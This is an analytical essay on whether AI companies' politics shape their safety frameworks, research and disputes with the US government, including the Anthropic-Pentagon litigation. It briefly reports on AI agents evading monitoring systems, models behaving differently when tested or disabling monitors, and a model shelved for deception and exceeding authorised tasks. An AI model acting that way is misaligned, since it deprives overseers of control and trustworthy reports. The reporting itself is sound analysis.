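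Meta is harder to classify. Mark Zuckerberg relaxed the company's speech rules just before Trump returned to office, and when it released Llama 4, Meta said it wanted to remove the left-leaning bias common to leading models. Yet Llama was the furthest left of the eight models in the role-plays.

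## Does ideology predict attention to misuse and catastrophic risk?

The politics of a company's leaders have had some influence on what its models will say, most clearly at xAI. That influence is much harder to find in how companies prepare for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies whose leaders disagree about Donald Trump track many of the same dangers, and people's beliefs about AI seem to predict their priorities better than their party does. Elon Musk is an exception, because xAI has a poor safety record even though he has long warned that AI could destroy humanity.

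### What the companies track

The table compares the companies' main frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI published its current framework in April 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's framework and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* are newer. xAI's entry comes from its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, so the entry is a weaker guide to what the company does now.

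| Company | Tracks | Sets no threshold for | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI that speeds up AI research | Persuasion; nuclear weapons are a research topic only | "High" ability requires safeguards before release, and "Critical" ability requires them during development |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Cyberattack, persuasion | Crossing a threshold calls for a strong argument that the risk is contained, but Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
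| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, automated AI research, evading oversight | Bias and job losses, which none of the others tracks either | Early-warning tests lead to a response plan, and a model at a critical level needs a safety case before outside release |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack (including mass fraud), loss of control | Persuasion, nuclear weapons | A model that could substantially contribute to a catastrophe needs safeguards before release, or before further development in the worst cases |
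| xAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | Persuasion, automated AI research | Numerical limits, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |

All five companies worry about AI helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and four describe the amateur in nearly the same way. OpenAI asks whether a model would meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science degree, Google refers to people with low to medium resources, and Meta refers to small groups with low or moderate skill.

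Some of this agreement comes from copying. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which risks to track, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards resemble Anthropic's. We therefore can't treat the five documents as five independent judgments. But a company whose leaders wanted a very different list of risks could have written one.

The differences between the lists don't follow party lines. Anthropic's politically active staff donate almost entirely to Democrats, who tend to worry more than Republicans about disinformation, yet Anthropic, unlike Google, has no threshold for persuasion. Meta relaxed its rules on hateful speech just before Trump returned to office, but it counts automated scams among its possible catastrophes. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers content safety separately from catastrophic risk, so a leader can loosen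 the rules for one without changing those for the other.

A company can act on a danger that its framework doesn't cover. Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold, but in April 2026 the company gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts.

#### How firmly do they bind themselves?

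Views on regulation might show up more in the strength of a company's promises than in its list of dangers. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

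Anthropic has weakened its promise to delay, which now applies if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also wants outside bodies, perhaps under national laws, to judge whether every leading developer's safety case is good enough, as we would expect from leaders who favour regulation. But competition explains the weaker promise better than ideology does, since Anthropic's leaders were funding supporters of AI regulation in the same year that they weakened their promise.

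OpenAI and Google also take their competitors' actions into account. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, as long as it says so publicly, stays more protective than the other developer and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind considers whether a public model already has the same ability and weaker protections. These clauses are sensible if a company's restraint would achieve nothing, but they also mean that one reckless company could lead several others to lower their standards.

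### Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion?

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. The company published its second version on 15 April 2025, and these were its first changes to the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

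- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can show how close a model is to enabling that harm.
- Severe: the harm would cause enough deaths, injuries or economic damage to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
- Net new: people could not already do it, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

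OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and pointed to its definition of severe harm, but did not address each one. Measurability is unlikely to be the obstacle, because OpenAI had been grading models on persuasion since its first framework. Cheap propaganda tailored to each voter could well be net new, since that criterion takes cost into account. Severity and speed are harder to satisfy. A chatbot that swung an election might kill nobody and destroy no property, so the harm would be close to zero by OpenAI's definition. The harm would probably also build up over weeks, although it would be hard to undo because a country can't easily rerun an election.

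OpenAI makes a value judgment when it counts deaths and economic losses but not damage to institutions. Saeri and colleagues made a different one in their survey of experts, where the definition of catastrophe included the global collapse of democracy. OpenAI's choice is political in the broad sense, but not obviously left-wing or right-wing.

#### Where it went

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would handle persuasion by other means, including the Model Spec, which forbids using its products to manipulate political views; limits on using them for campaigning and lobbying; and investigations of misuse, such as covert influence operations. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI had supported bills in Florida and California on labelling the origin of AI content, so it was then backing AI legislation in both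 a Republican and a Democratic state.

Critics complain that these measures replace testing before release with a response afterwards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, and warned that its list of changes was incomplete. Monitoring can catch a propaganda network after it has begun using ChatGPT, but OpenAI can't use it to learn in advance that its next model will be far more persuasive than the last. Google's experiments on manipulation suggest that a company can study this capability in controlled conditions.

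The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes some criticisms unrelated to persuasion. It argues that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The first point is mostly right, although the framework also calls for a report on misalignment if a model can act independently for long periods and is rated High in any tracked category. OpenAI has committed to less testing for this kind of autonomy because it is only a research topic in the framework.

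#### Was the motive political?

It is reasonable to suspect that OpenAI had a political reason to stop describing persuasion as a potential catastrophe, because many Republicans regarded efforts against disinformation as censorship. The change came in April 2025, three months after Trump returned to office, but the timing is poor evidence of a political motive. OpenAI had left the framework unchanged for 16 months, and a revision at any time in the following year would have looked just as well timed.

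In the same revision, OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons and made them a research topic, a change that is hard to explain as a favour to either party. OpenAI kept its ban on political campaigning, while Anthropic relaxed its own that year. Sam Altman led OpenAI both when it began tracking persuasion and when it stopped.

Other companies made different choices under the same administration. Google began tracking manipulation five months later and told Axios that it had developed new tests for manipulation (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). OpenAI listed manipulation again in May 2026, while Trump was still president, in a framework it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The framework sets capability levels for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation, where OpenAI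 calls its approach exploratory.

To establish a political motive, we would need internal messages, or signs that OpenAI applied its criteria more strictly to persuasion than to other risks. There is a hint of such uneven treatment. OpenAI tracks AI that speeds up AI research because faster progress could outrun human oversight, which is a rather indirect route to thousands of deaths. Persuasion could cause deaths by an equally indirect route, such as propaganda that helps start a war. But the uneven treatment suggests that OpenAI feared runaway AI more than propaganda, which is a belief about technology that people in either party could hold.

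### How much work do they actually do?

Writing a framework takes little effort, so the work a company does is better evidence of its priorities. The available measures of that work are incomplete.

One measure of attention is the number of research papers on each subject. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It found that company research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to bias declined. It also found gaps in research on misinformation and on persuasive or addictive features.

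Almost all of that period came before Trump's second term, so the new administration can't have caused the trend. It's also hard to attribute the trend to left-wing staff, because we might have expected them to do more work on bias. But counting papers is a crude method, since a company may keep its best work on bioweapons secret, and a minor paper counts as much as one that took a large team two years.

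Another measure is how much computing power a company uses for safety, since it can't use that power for anything else. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing added roughly 20% to the computing used to run them. At that rate, monitoring $10 million of computing would cost about $2 million. Other companies would have to publish similar figures before this measure could show which company does the most.

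Staffing is harder to compare because the people who block questions about explosives may count as safety staff at one company and as product engineers at another. The clearest figure is for xAI, whose team for preventing major harms has two or three people.

#### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies. Its *AI Safety Index* for December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent losing control of very powerful AI.

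These grades are weak evidence that party matters, even before considering other explanations. The two companies at the bottom are the ones whose chief executives moved most visibly towards Trump, but two companies picked at random from the five would have a one in ten chance of being the bottom two. The pattern also depends on treating OpenAI as a company of the left, although its president gave millions to a group that supports Trump.

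The timing also weakens the political explanation, because the Institute gave Meta an F in December 2024, a month before Mark Zuckerberg relaxed the company's speech rules. A more likely reason for the low marks is that Meta publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which anyone can then copy and modify. A company can't monitor or withdraw a model that other people run themselves.

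Assessments from 2026 were more detailed but covered fewer companies. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tentatively agreed with Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. Its *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. So even the two companies with the best grades had serious weaknesses, regardless of their leaders' views of Trump.

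#### Do companies work on what experts fear most?

The frameworks cover some of the five risks that experts ranked highest, in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, much better than others:

| Risk | How the frameworks treat it |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | All five companies set thresholds |
| Competition between developers | No threshold, though three companies allow competitors' behaviour to affect their own safeguards |
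| Weapons and cyberattacks | All five cover biological weapons, and all but Anthropic have a cyber threshold |
| Power centralisation | No threshold of its own, though Anthropic mentions sudden shifts in the balance of power |
| False information | Google has a threshold for manipulation, and OpenAI lists it only in the framework it wrote to meet legal requirements |

The ranking is not very precise. The experts thought dangerous capabilities more likely than competition to cause a catastrophe, but the margins of error overlap.

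The companies mostly track risks they can test by giving a model a task. It is much easier to measure whether a model can find a software flaw than whether an industry is competing recklessly. Experts also thought inequality and unemployment had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even with practical precautions, but no company has a threshold for either. If egalitarian politics strongly influenced these frameworks, at least one company with left-leaning staff might have included these risks, though a company could still study them outside its framework.

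Anthropic addresses one form of concentrated power by recommending that, once AI can automate research, developers stop even their own chief executives from getting around the rules on internal use. That rule would probably appeal both to people on the left who distrust corporations and to libertarians who distrust anyone with too much power.

### Four hard cases

Several events since 2023 suggest that party is not a good guide to safety priorities. They don't fit the expectation that executives on the right would worry less about catastrophe and that companies that oppose regulation would rarely hold back a model.

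#### Musk's warnings

Musk has warned since at least 2014 that AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, and in 2023 he signed its open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In August 2024, a month after endorsing Trump, he said California should probably pass SB 1047, the safety-testing bill that OpenAI opposed. His move to the right therefore didn't stop him from supporting a bill that many Democrats in Congress thought went too far.

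A founder's fear of catastrophe clearly isn't enough to make a company careful. Musk fears extinction, but his company, xAI, had a tiny safety team and got a D from an institute he had helped to fund.

One explanation is that Musk's politics influence the remedy he prefers. He has argued that an AI that seeks the truth and is curious about the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out, and that training a model to be politically correct teaches it to lie. If he believes this, then to him removing "woke" restrictions is a kind of safety work. xAI's 2025 framework fits this view, since one of its limits for loss of control was that a model should lie in less than half of the cases in an honesty test. That is still a low standard, because a company that thought dishonesty could lead to extinction should want a model that lies far less often.

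#### The call for a slowdown

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development in September 2026 and that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk backed him. Amodei supported Kamala Harris in 2024 and Musk spent heavily to elect Trump, so party is a poor explanation for their agreement. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had already publicly expressed concern in 2023, when they signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

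In November, Amodei published a detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It proposed outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor, but opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Musk had backed only the call in September, but he and Sacks, two of Trump's best-known allies in technology, seem to disagree about how much AI needs to slow down.

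However, a company gives up fairly little by supporting a slowdown, and none of the four had to stop work alone. A company that is behind gains if the leader slows down, and a company that is ahead gains if the rules stop others from catching up.

#### OpenAI's delays

A company gives up more when it holds back a model. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's president was funding opponents of state AI laws, so the case fits the prediction that people who oppose binding laws may still support voluntary safety work.

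OpenAI had already slowed down in the summer, partly because an upcoming Astra model might have Critical hacking ability, a possibility it announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it planned to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

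This was expensive, but it may not have been the halt that the framework requires at the Critical level, because some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether that security was adequate, and OpenAI had left that judgment to itself.

OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons for the delays. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or does things they haven't authorised, and the August pause partly followed a security incident involving another AI company, Hugging Face. Customers also didn't wait long, since OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* says that stricter requirements are slowing OpenAI's releases, but a year's delay would be stronger evidence of conviction than a delay of several weeks.

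#### A Chinese company removes hacking material

Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

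The way Moonshot distributes its models probably explains this decision, which is hard to attribute to American arguments between left and right. After Moonshot published the weights in November, it could no longer see what people did with the model or close anyone's account. Removing dangerous knowledge before release is one of the few protections that still partly works after that, although a determined hacker could restore some of the knowledge with further training. Moonshot may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers or officials in Beijing.

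### Beliefs about AI as a rival explanation

If party predicts so little, people's beliefs about how dangerous AI will be, and how soon, might predict more. Suppose one executive thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, while another thinks the chance is 0.01%. With 8 billion people alive, the first executive's expected death toll is 800 million and the second's is 800,000. That thousandfold difference is much larger than any plausible difference between a liberal and a conservative in how much they care about preventing deaths.

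Expectations about timing matter in a similar way. Whatever their politics, someone who expects AI to surpass human researchers in two years has a reason to spend money on alignment now, while someone who expects it in forty years could reasonably spend the money on preventing fraud and biased answers first.

The best large-scale evidence is Lundgren and Tallberg's survey of the public, in which seeing AI as a risk predicted support for regulation much better than ideology did. AI leaders are too few for a study like that, but some well-known examples show that fear of AI and party can come apart:

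| | Treats extinction as a serious risk | Dismisses the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed Trump in 2024 | Dario Amodei | Yann LeCun |
| Backed Trump in 2024 | Elon Musk | Marc Andreessen |

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is a frequent critic of Trump and has called the idea that AI threatens humanity ridiculous. Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) makes a similar case from a more free-market position. These four examples show that we can't infer an executive's view of extinction risk from their vote. There could still be a correlation, because someone could find four such examples even if most people on the right were unconcerned.

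#### The role of effective altruism

Many people at AI companies came to these beliefs through effective altruism, the movement that also influenced many of Anthropic's political donors. Some of its members concluded that preventing human extinction would do more good than almost anything else, because it would also protect everyone who might live in the future. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds work on extinction risks, led Anthropic's first large round of investment in 2021.

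But links to effective altruism don't neatly separate one AI company from another. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the movement's largest funder, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Most effective altruists also lean left, so in a company full of them, researchers who worried about extinction would usually be Democrats too. An outsider could easily attribute their work to their politics when it came from their beliefs about AI.

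#### Meta's change of direction

Meta may be the best available case for separating ideology from attention to catastrophic risk, because its leader's politics and its attention to catastrophe seemed to move in opposite directions. After Zuckerberg relaxed the company's speech rules, Meta widened its safety framework, which it says has a new section on loss of control. It now tests whether models behave differently when they detect an evaluation, and whether they could disable the systems that monitor them.

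In the meantime, LeCun had left Meta and Alexandr Wang had become chief AI officer. Before joining, Wang had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which treats very powerful AI as a threat to national security and warns about losing control of it. Under the new framework, the chief AI officer oversees the whole process of testing and approving models. The new section therefore fits a change in leaders' beliefs about AI much better than a move to the political right.

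The case is far from conclusive. LeCun ran long-term research and may have had little say over the old framework. Meta's models had also become more capable, and new laws in California and Europe now required large developers to plan for loss of control. Either change could have led Meta to write the same section under a chief AI officer who thought the danger was imaginary.

Financial and professional interests may also shape beliefs about danger. A company that makes money by giving away its models has an incentive to believe they are harmless, and a researcher who has spent ten years on alignment has a similar incentive to believe the work matters. To find out whether the beliefs or the interests come first, somebody would have to record what people believed about AI before they joined a company, then follow what they worked on and which releases they opposed.

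## Can ideology be told apart from money, law and government pressure?

Ideology can only partly be told apart from these pressures, and doing so has become harder since 2025. The American government now rewards some kinds of safety work and has punished a company over another kind. New laws require documents that companies used to write by choice. Companies also sell different products, which expose them to different complaints. Any of these pressures can lead a company to act as an outsider would expect from its leaders' politics.

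### What governments want safety to mean

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order that covers only the language models federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) set out the details that December. A model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and its developer must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

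According to guidance from the Department of Energy (2026), agencies must put both principles into every new order for a language model and get enough information from the seller to check that the model complies. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model’s political bias* describes this as a requirement to measure political slant.

OpenAI published its test of political slant in October 2025 and Anthropic in November, after the order but before the guidance. The order gave any company that hoped to sell to the government a reason to do this work, whether its leaders supported Trump or Harris, though both companies may have wanted even-handed models anyway. Slant testing from before July 2025 is therefore better evidence of what a company's leaders believe about speech. If companies did the later work in response to the order, it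 was influenced by the president's ideology rather than their own.

Governments also changed the public institutes that test AI models. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The new center's remit emphasised cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

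A Labour government and a Republican one thus moved in much the same direction within four months. This counts against the view that a narrow, security-based idea of safety is distinctly right-wing.

The new remits matter because companies prepare for the tests they expect. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the American center examine their models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) lists the subjects as cybersecurity, misuse and national security. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an executive order in June encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts. These reviews give a safety manager a reason to hire a specialist in hacking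 over one in racial bias.

This pressure can't explain everything, though. OpenAI's first framework already covered cyberattacks and weapons in 2023, and companies' research on bias began to decline before Trump returned to office.

#### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact on safety. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan that centres on independent audits and internal controls and leaves companies to regulate themselves. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control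 standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The pact has no legal force, but refusing the president in public could hurt a company, so executives had good reason to sign whatever they thought of audits. If xAI, despite its poor safety record, now hires an outside auditor, we will learn very little about Elon Musk's beliefs. We would learn more from seeing which companies go beyond the pact, for instance by letting the auditor publish its findings without permission.

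Laws also make it harder to infer a company's beliefs from its safety policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans, so publishing one no longer shows that a company cares about catastrophe. OpenAI is an unusually clear example. Of its two current frameworks, only the one it wrote to meet legal requirements lists manipulation. Sam Altman led the company when it wrote both, so a difference in leaders' politics can't be the reason.

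### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The usage policy that applied to them always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and for two years the Pentagon didn't treat those limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. This history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which also reproduces much of the two sides' correspondence.

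That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In a January 2026 memo, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered officials to put similar words into every AI contract, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

Dario Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for the limits on weapons and surveillance. On weapons, he argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. People who disagree about the use of military force could still test that claim together. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was never written to address. This reason is political in a way the first is not, because it depends much more on a view of how far the state should be able to watch its citizens.

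Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress designed with sabotage in mind. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they treat the company as both dangerous and essential.

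Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth announced that no business working with the military could deal with Anthropic at all, and accused it of putting "Silicon Valley ideology" above American lives. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

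#### Two courts, two answers about motive

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They disagreed about why the government had acted:

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |
| Actions under review | Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, and a designation under an older purchasing law | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 law |
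| Cause | Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The measures were unlawful | The exclusion stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin applied a counterfactual test. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that the government hadn't proved this. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as the only reason to single it out. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)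 called the ruling a major victory for the company.

It lasted less than a month in practice. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the opposite result in Washington. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had shown that it could not alter or switch off a model already in use. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use models "trapped in amber". Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a supplier that states its limits openly.

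The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. They concern different laws, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law she applied. In the majority's finding, the protected speech was Anthropic's support for AI regulation, while Lin focused on its public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations. A reader could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon would have stopped buying Claude over the contract dispute alone, but that the wider ban was a punishment, because a disagreement about weapons doesn't explain why the federal housing finance agency also had to stop using Claude.

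On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018. Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its switch to other suppliers, as MeriTalk reported. But Lin's order cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

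#### What each side says about politics

Anthropic says the government retaliated against it for its views. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei listed three reasons for the government's treatment of the company, of which only the first is about party: it hadn't supported Trump, it had supported AI regulation, and it had kept its two limits.

The administration has explained its measures against Anthropic in two ways. In public, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, it attacked Anthropic as a liberal company trying to dictate military policy. In court, it said that politics played no part and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking out. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes government lawyers arguing that AI models are so "staggeringly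 enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect them like hardware.

AFPI, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, gives the strongest version of the government's case. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but says a supplier should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Plenty of people on the left also dislike technology executives making decisions that belong to elected officials.

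Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) notes that punishing a company for refusing to do something isn't automatically punishing it for speech. But it treats the insults from Trump and Hegseth as close to an admission that Anthropic's opinions were part of the problem, which seems right. Relations were already poor before the Pentagon dispute came to a head. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, criticised Anthropic's calls for regulation. Amodei responded by stressing how often the company agreed with Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025).

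OpenAI named almost the same limits as Anthropic and still got a Pentagon contract. But OpenAI accepted different contract terms, and its president was a major donor to Trump's super PAC, so comparing the two companies can't show which of these differences mattered.

The dispute also makes other companies' behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries. Every competitor could see this. In April, Google signed a contract that gave it no veto over lawful uses. Its leaders might have approved of the terms, or they might have feared the same treatment as Anthropic. Refusing such terms, however, is now stronger evidence of conviction than it was in 2025.

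### What the product makes urgent

A company's products predict many of its worries without any reference to politics:

| What the company sells | Problems likely to cost it money |
|---|---|
| A social network | Hateful posts, sexual images, complaints of censorship |
| A chatbot for the general public | Slanted answers, harm to vulnerable users |
| Coding agents for businesses | Hacking, agents that exceed their instructions |
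| Models with public weights | Misuse that the company can't stop after release |
| Cloud services for governments | Restrictions that officials won't accept |

Much of what companies do fits this table. The loudest arguments about speech involve Meta and X, which both run social networks. Anthropic sells heavily to businesses, and it restricted access to Mythos Preview because of hacking. Either kind of company would face the same complaints if a socialist ran it.

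Commercial pressure is a weaker explanation for the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic's has no threshold for cyberattack, although a company with its products would be expected to be among the first to write one. Meta's has none for persuasion, although foreign governments have used Facebook for propaganda. Perhaps commercial pressure affects releases and day-to-day rules more, because customers notice changes to those and few customers read the frameworks.

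A commercial motive can also be made to fit any decision. Whichever way Amodei had answered the Pentagon, somebody could have found a commercial reason afterwards. A commercial explanation is worth little unless someone predicts beforehand which choice would be more profitable, ideally using the company's own estimates.

One remedy is to compare only companies with similar products. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents, and X competes with Meta's Threads. If two such companies treat the same request differently, differences between their products are unlikely to be the reason.

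But products partly depend on beliefs. Musk complained about Twitter's limits on speech before he bought it, so his politics are part of the reason he owns a social network. Comparing him only with other owners of social networks leaves out that influence. Ignoring products would exaggerate the effect of ideology, but adjusting for them could hide some of it, so the best a researcher can do is report results with and without that adjustment.

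### Six companies are too few

Suppose a researcher studies six companies, three with leaders on the left and three with leaders on the right, and ranks them by the share of safety staff who work on bias. The three left-led companies rank highest. How strong is this evidence that ideology shapes what companies treat as safety?

There are 20 ways to choose which three of six companies come top:

(6 × 5 × 4) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 20

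If politics makes no difference, all 20 arrangements are equally likely, so the predicted one, with the left-led companies on top, has a 5% chance of occurring. If the researcher would have found it just as interesting to see the right-led companies on top, two arrangements count and the chance is 10%. No result from six companies can be more convincing, because a perfect split is the most extreme one possible. If the companies in third and fourth place swap, the chance of a result at least that striking in the predicted direction doubles to 10%.

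Researchers rarely stop at one measure. They might look at staffing, papers, refusals and thresholds as well, and the chance that at least one of these splits perfectly by luck rises quickly:

| Unrelated measures | Predicted direction only | Either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% |

So a researcher who tries ten measures and accepts a split in either direction will probably find one even if ideology has no effect. Real measures overlap, since a company with many safety staff tends to also publish many papers. This overlap makes a chance split somewhat less likely than in the table. It also makes agreement among several measures weaker evidence, because they may be measuring the same thing.

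The usual correction for testing several measures divides the 5% threshold by the number of measures. With five measures, each result would need to have a probability of 1% or less of arising by chance. Six companies are too few to reach that. Ten would be enough, because a perfect split of five against five, in either direction, would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. But there may not be ten comparable American companies, and adding Chinese ones would bring in a different government.

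Having to decide which side each company belongs on makes a chance result more likely. OpenAI could go in either group because its leaders have donated to different sides. If two companies are clearly on the left, one is clearly on the right and three are debatable, there are three ways to make two equal groups. A researcher who tries all three has a 15% chance, rather than 5%, of finding a perfect split in the predicted direction by luck alone. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the groups, and one main measure, before looking at any results.

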